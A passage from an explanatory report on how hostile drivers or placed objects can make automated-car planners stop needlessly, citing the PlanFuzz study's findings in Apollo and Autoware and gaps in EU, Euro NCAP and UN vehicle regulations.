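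A cautious car is easier for an attacker to stop. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a program that searches for this weakness. It adds ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or other vehicles, to a simulated scene in positions where they should not affect the car's decision. If the planner abandons its plan anyway, PlanFuzz records a flaw.

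The program found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. In one case, Apollo added a fixed safety margin around every object, including objects beside the road, and so treated a clear lane as blocked. The margin was a cautious default, so more cautious defaults are not always better.

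An attacker could exploit another flaw just by driving behind the victim car. The victim car gave up a necessary lane change because a vehicle was following it, even though that vehicle was not going to change lanes.

Wan and colleagues also describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones for more than 10 minutes, although they could not confirm that its planner was at fault. A needless stop can be dangerous too, for example on a motorway exit or where other cars must use the oncoming lane to pass.

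A hostile driver could make a self-driving car stop by blocking its view. This is a serious objection to planners that stop whenever someone might be hidden, but not to slowing down. Stopping needlessly in a city street is usually much less harmful than hitting a pedestrian. The car can also creep forward until it can see better, so an obstruction delays it without trapping it. In van der Ploeg and colleagues' simulations, the planner stopped for the pedestrian and drove on once it could see more of the hidden area. A driver who kept moving to block the view could still delay such a car for a long time, and a remote operator might have to step in.

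### What regulators test

Safety rules have focused more on pedestrians who step out unexpectedly than on drivers who might deliberately hide them. Graubohm and colleagues reviewed the main requirements in 2023, including the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. None of the tests they describe involves another driver trying to cause a collision.

The EU regulation requires cars to minimise risk around pedestrians who may be hidden, but does not specify how much they should slow down. A car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it unless the time to collision (TTC) is below a minimum. That minimum rises with the car's speed, so at the same TTC, a slower car may have to avoid a collision that a faster car does not.

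Under the regulation, a car must slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues object that this is sometimes physically impossible. The car in the earlier example needs about 1.4 seconds to react and lose that much speed, so it could not comply if the person appeared one second before impact. The regulation's list of tests also did not include a child emerging from behind an obstruction.

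Euro NCAP and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had such tests for emergency braking, but the tests measure how well a car reacts, not whether it slowed down beforehand. In the Euro NCAP version, the child dummy moves at 5 km/h, half as fast as a young child can run.

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to manage threats to a vehicle's electronic systems. It does not seem to cover a hostile driver who neither sends the car false data nor tampers with it. A manufacturer could include such drivers in its own risk assessment, but the regulation does not clearly require this.

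Regulators have updated several of these rules since 2023, so Graubohm and colleagues' review may not reflect the current requirements. Adding a hostile driver to the tests would also be harder than adding another dummy. An automated car may slow down as it approaches, so testers already have to match the dummy's movements to the car's speed. A hostile driver would also have to respond to the car, and a manufacturer could prepare for any fixed manoeuvre. Regulators would probably need closed-loop simulations with attacks that the manufacturer had not seen, followed by a few track tests to check that the simulated car behaved like the real one.
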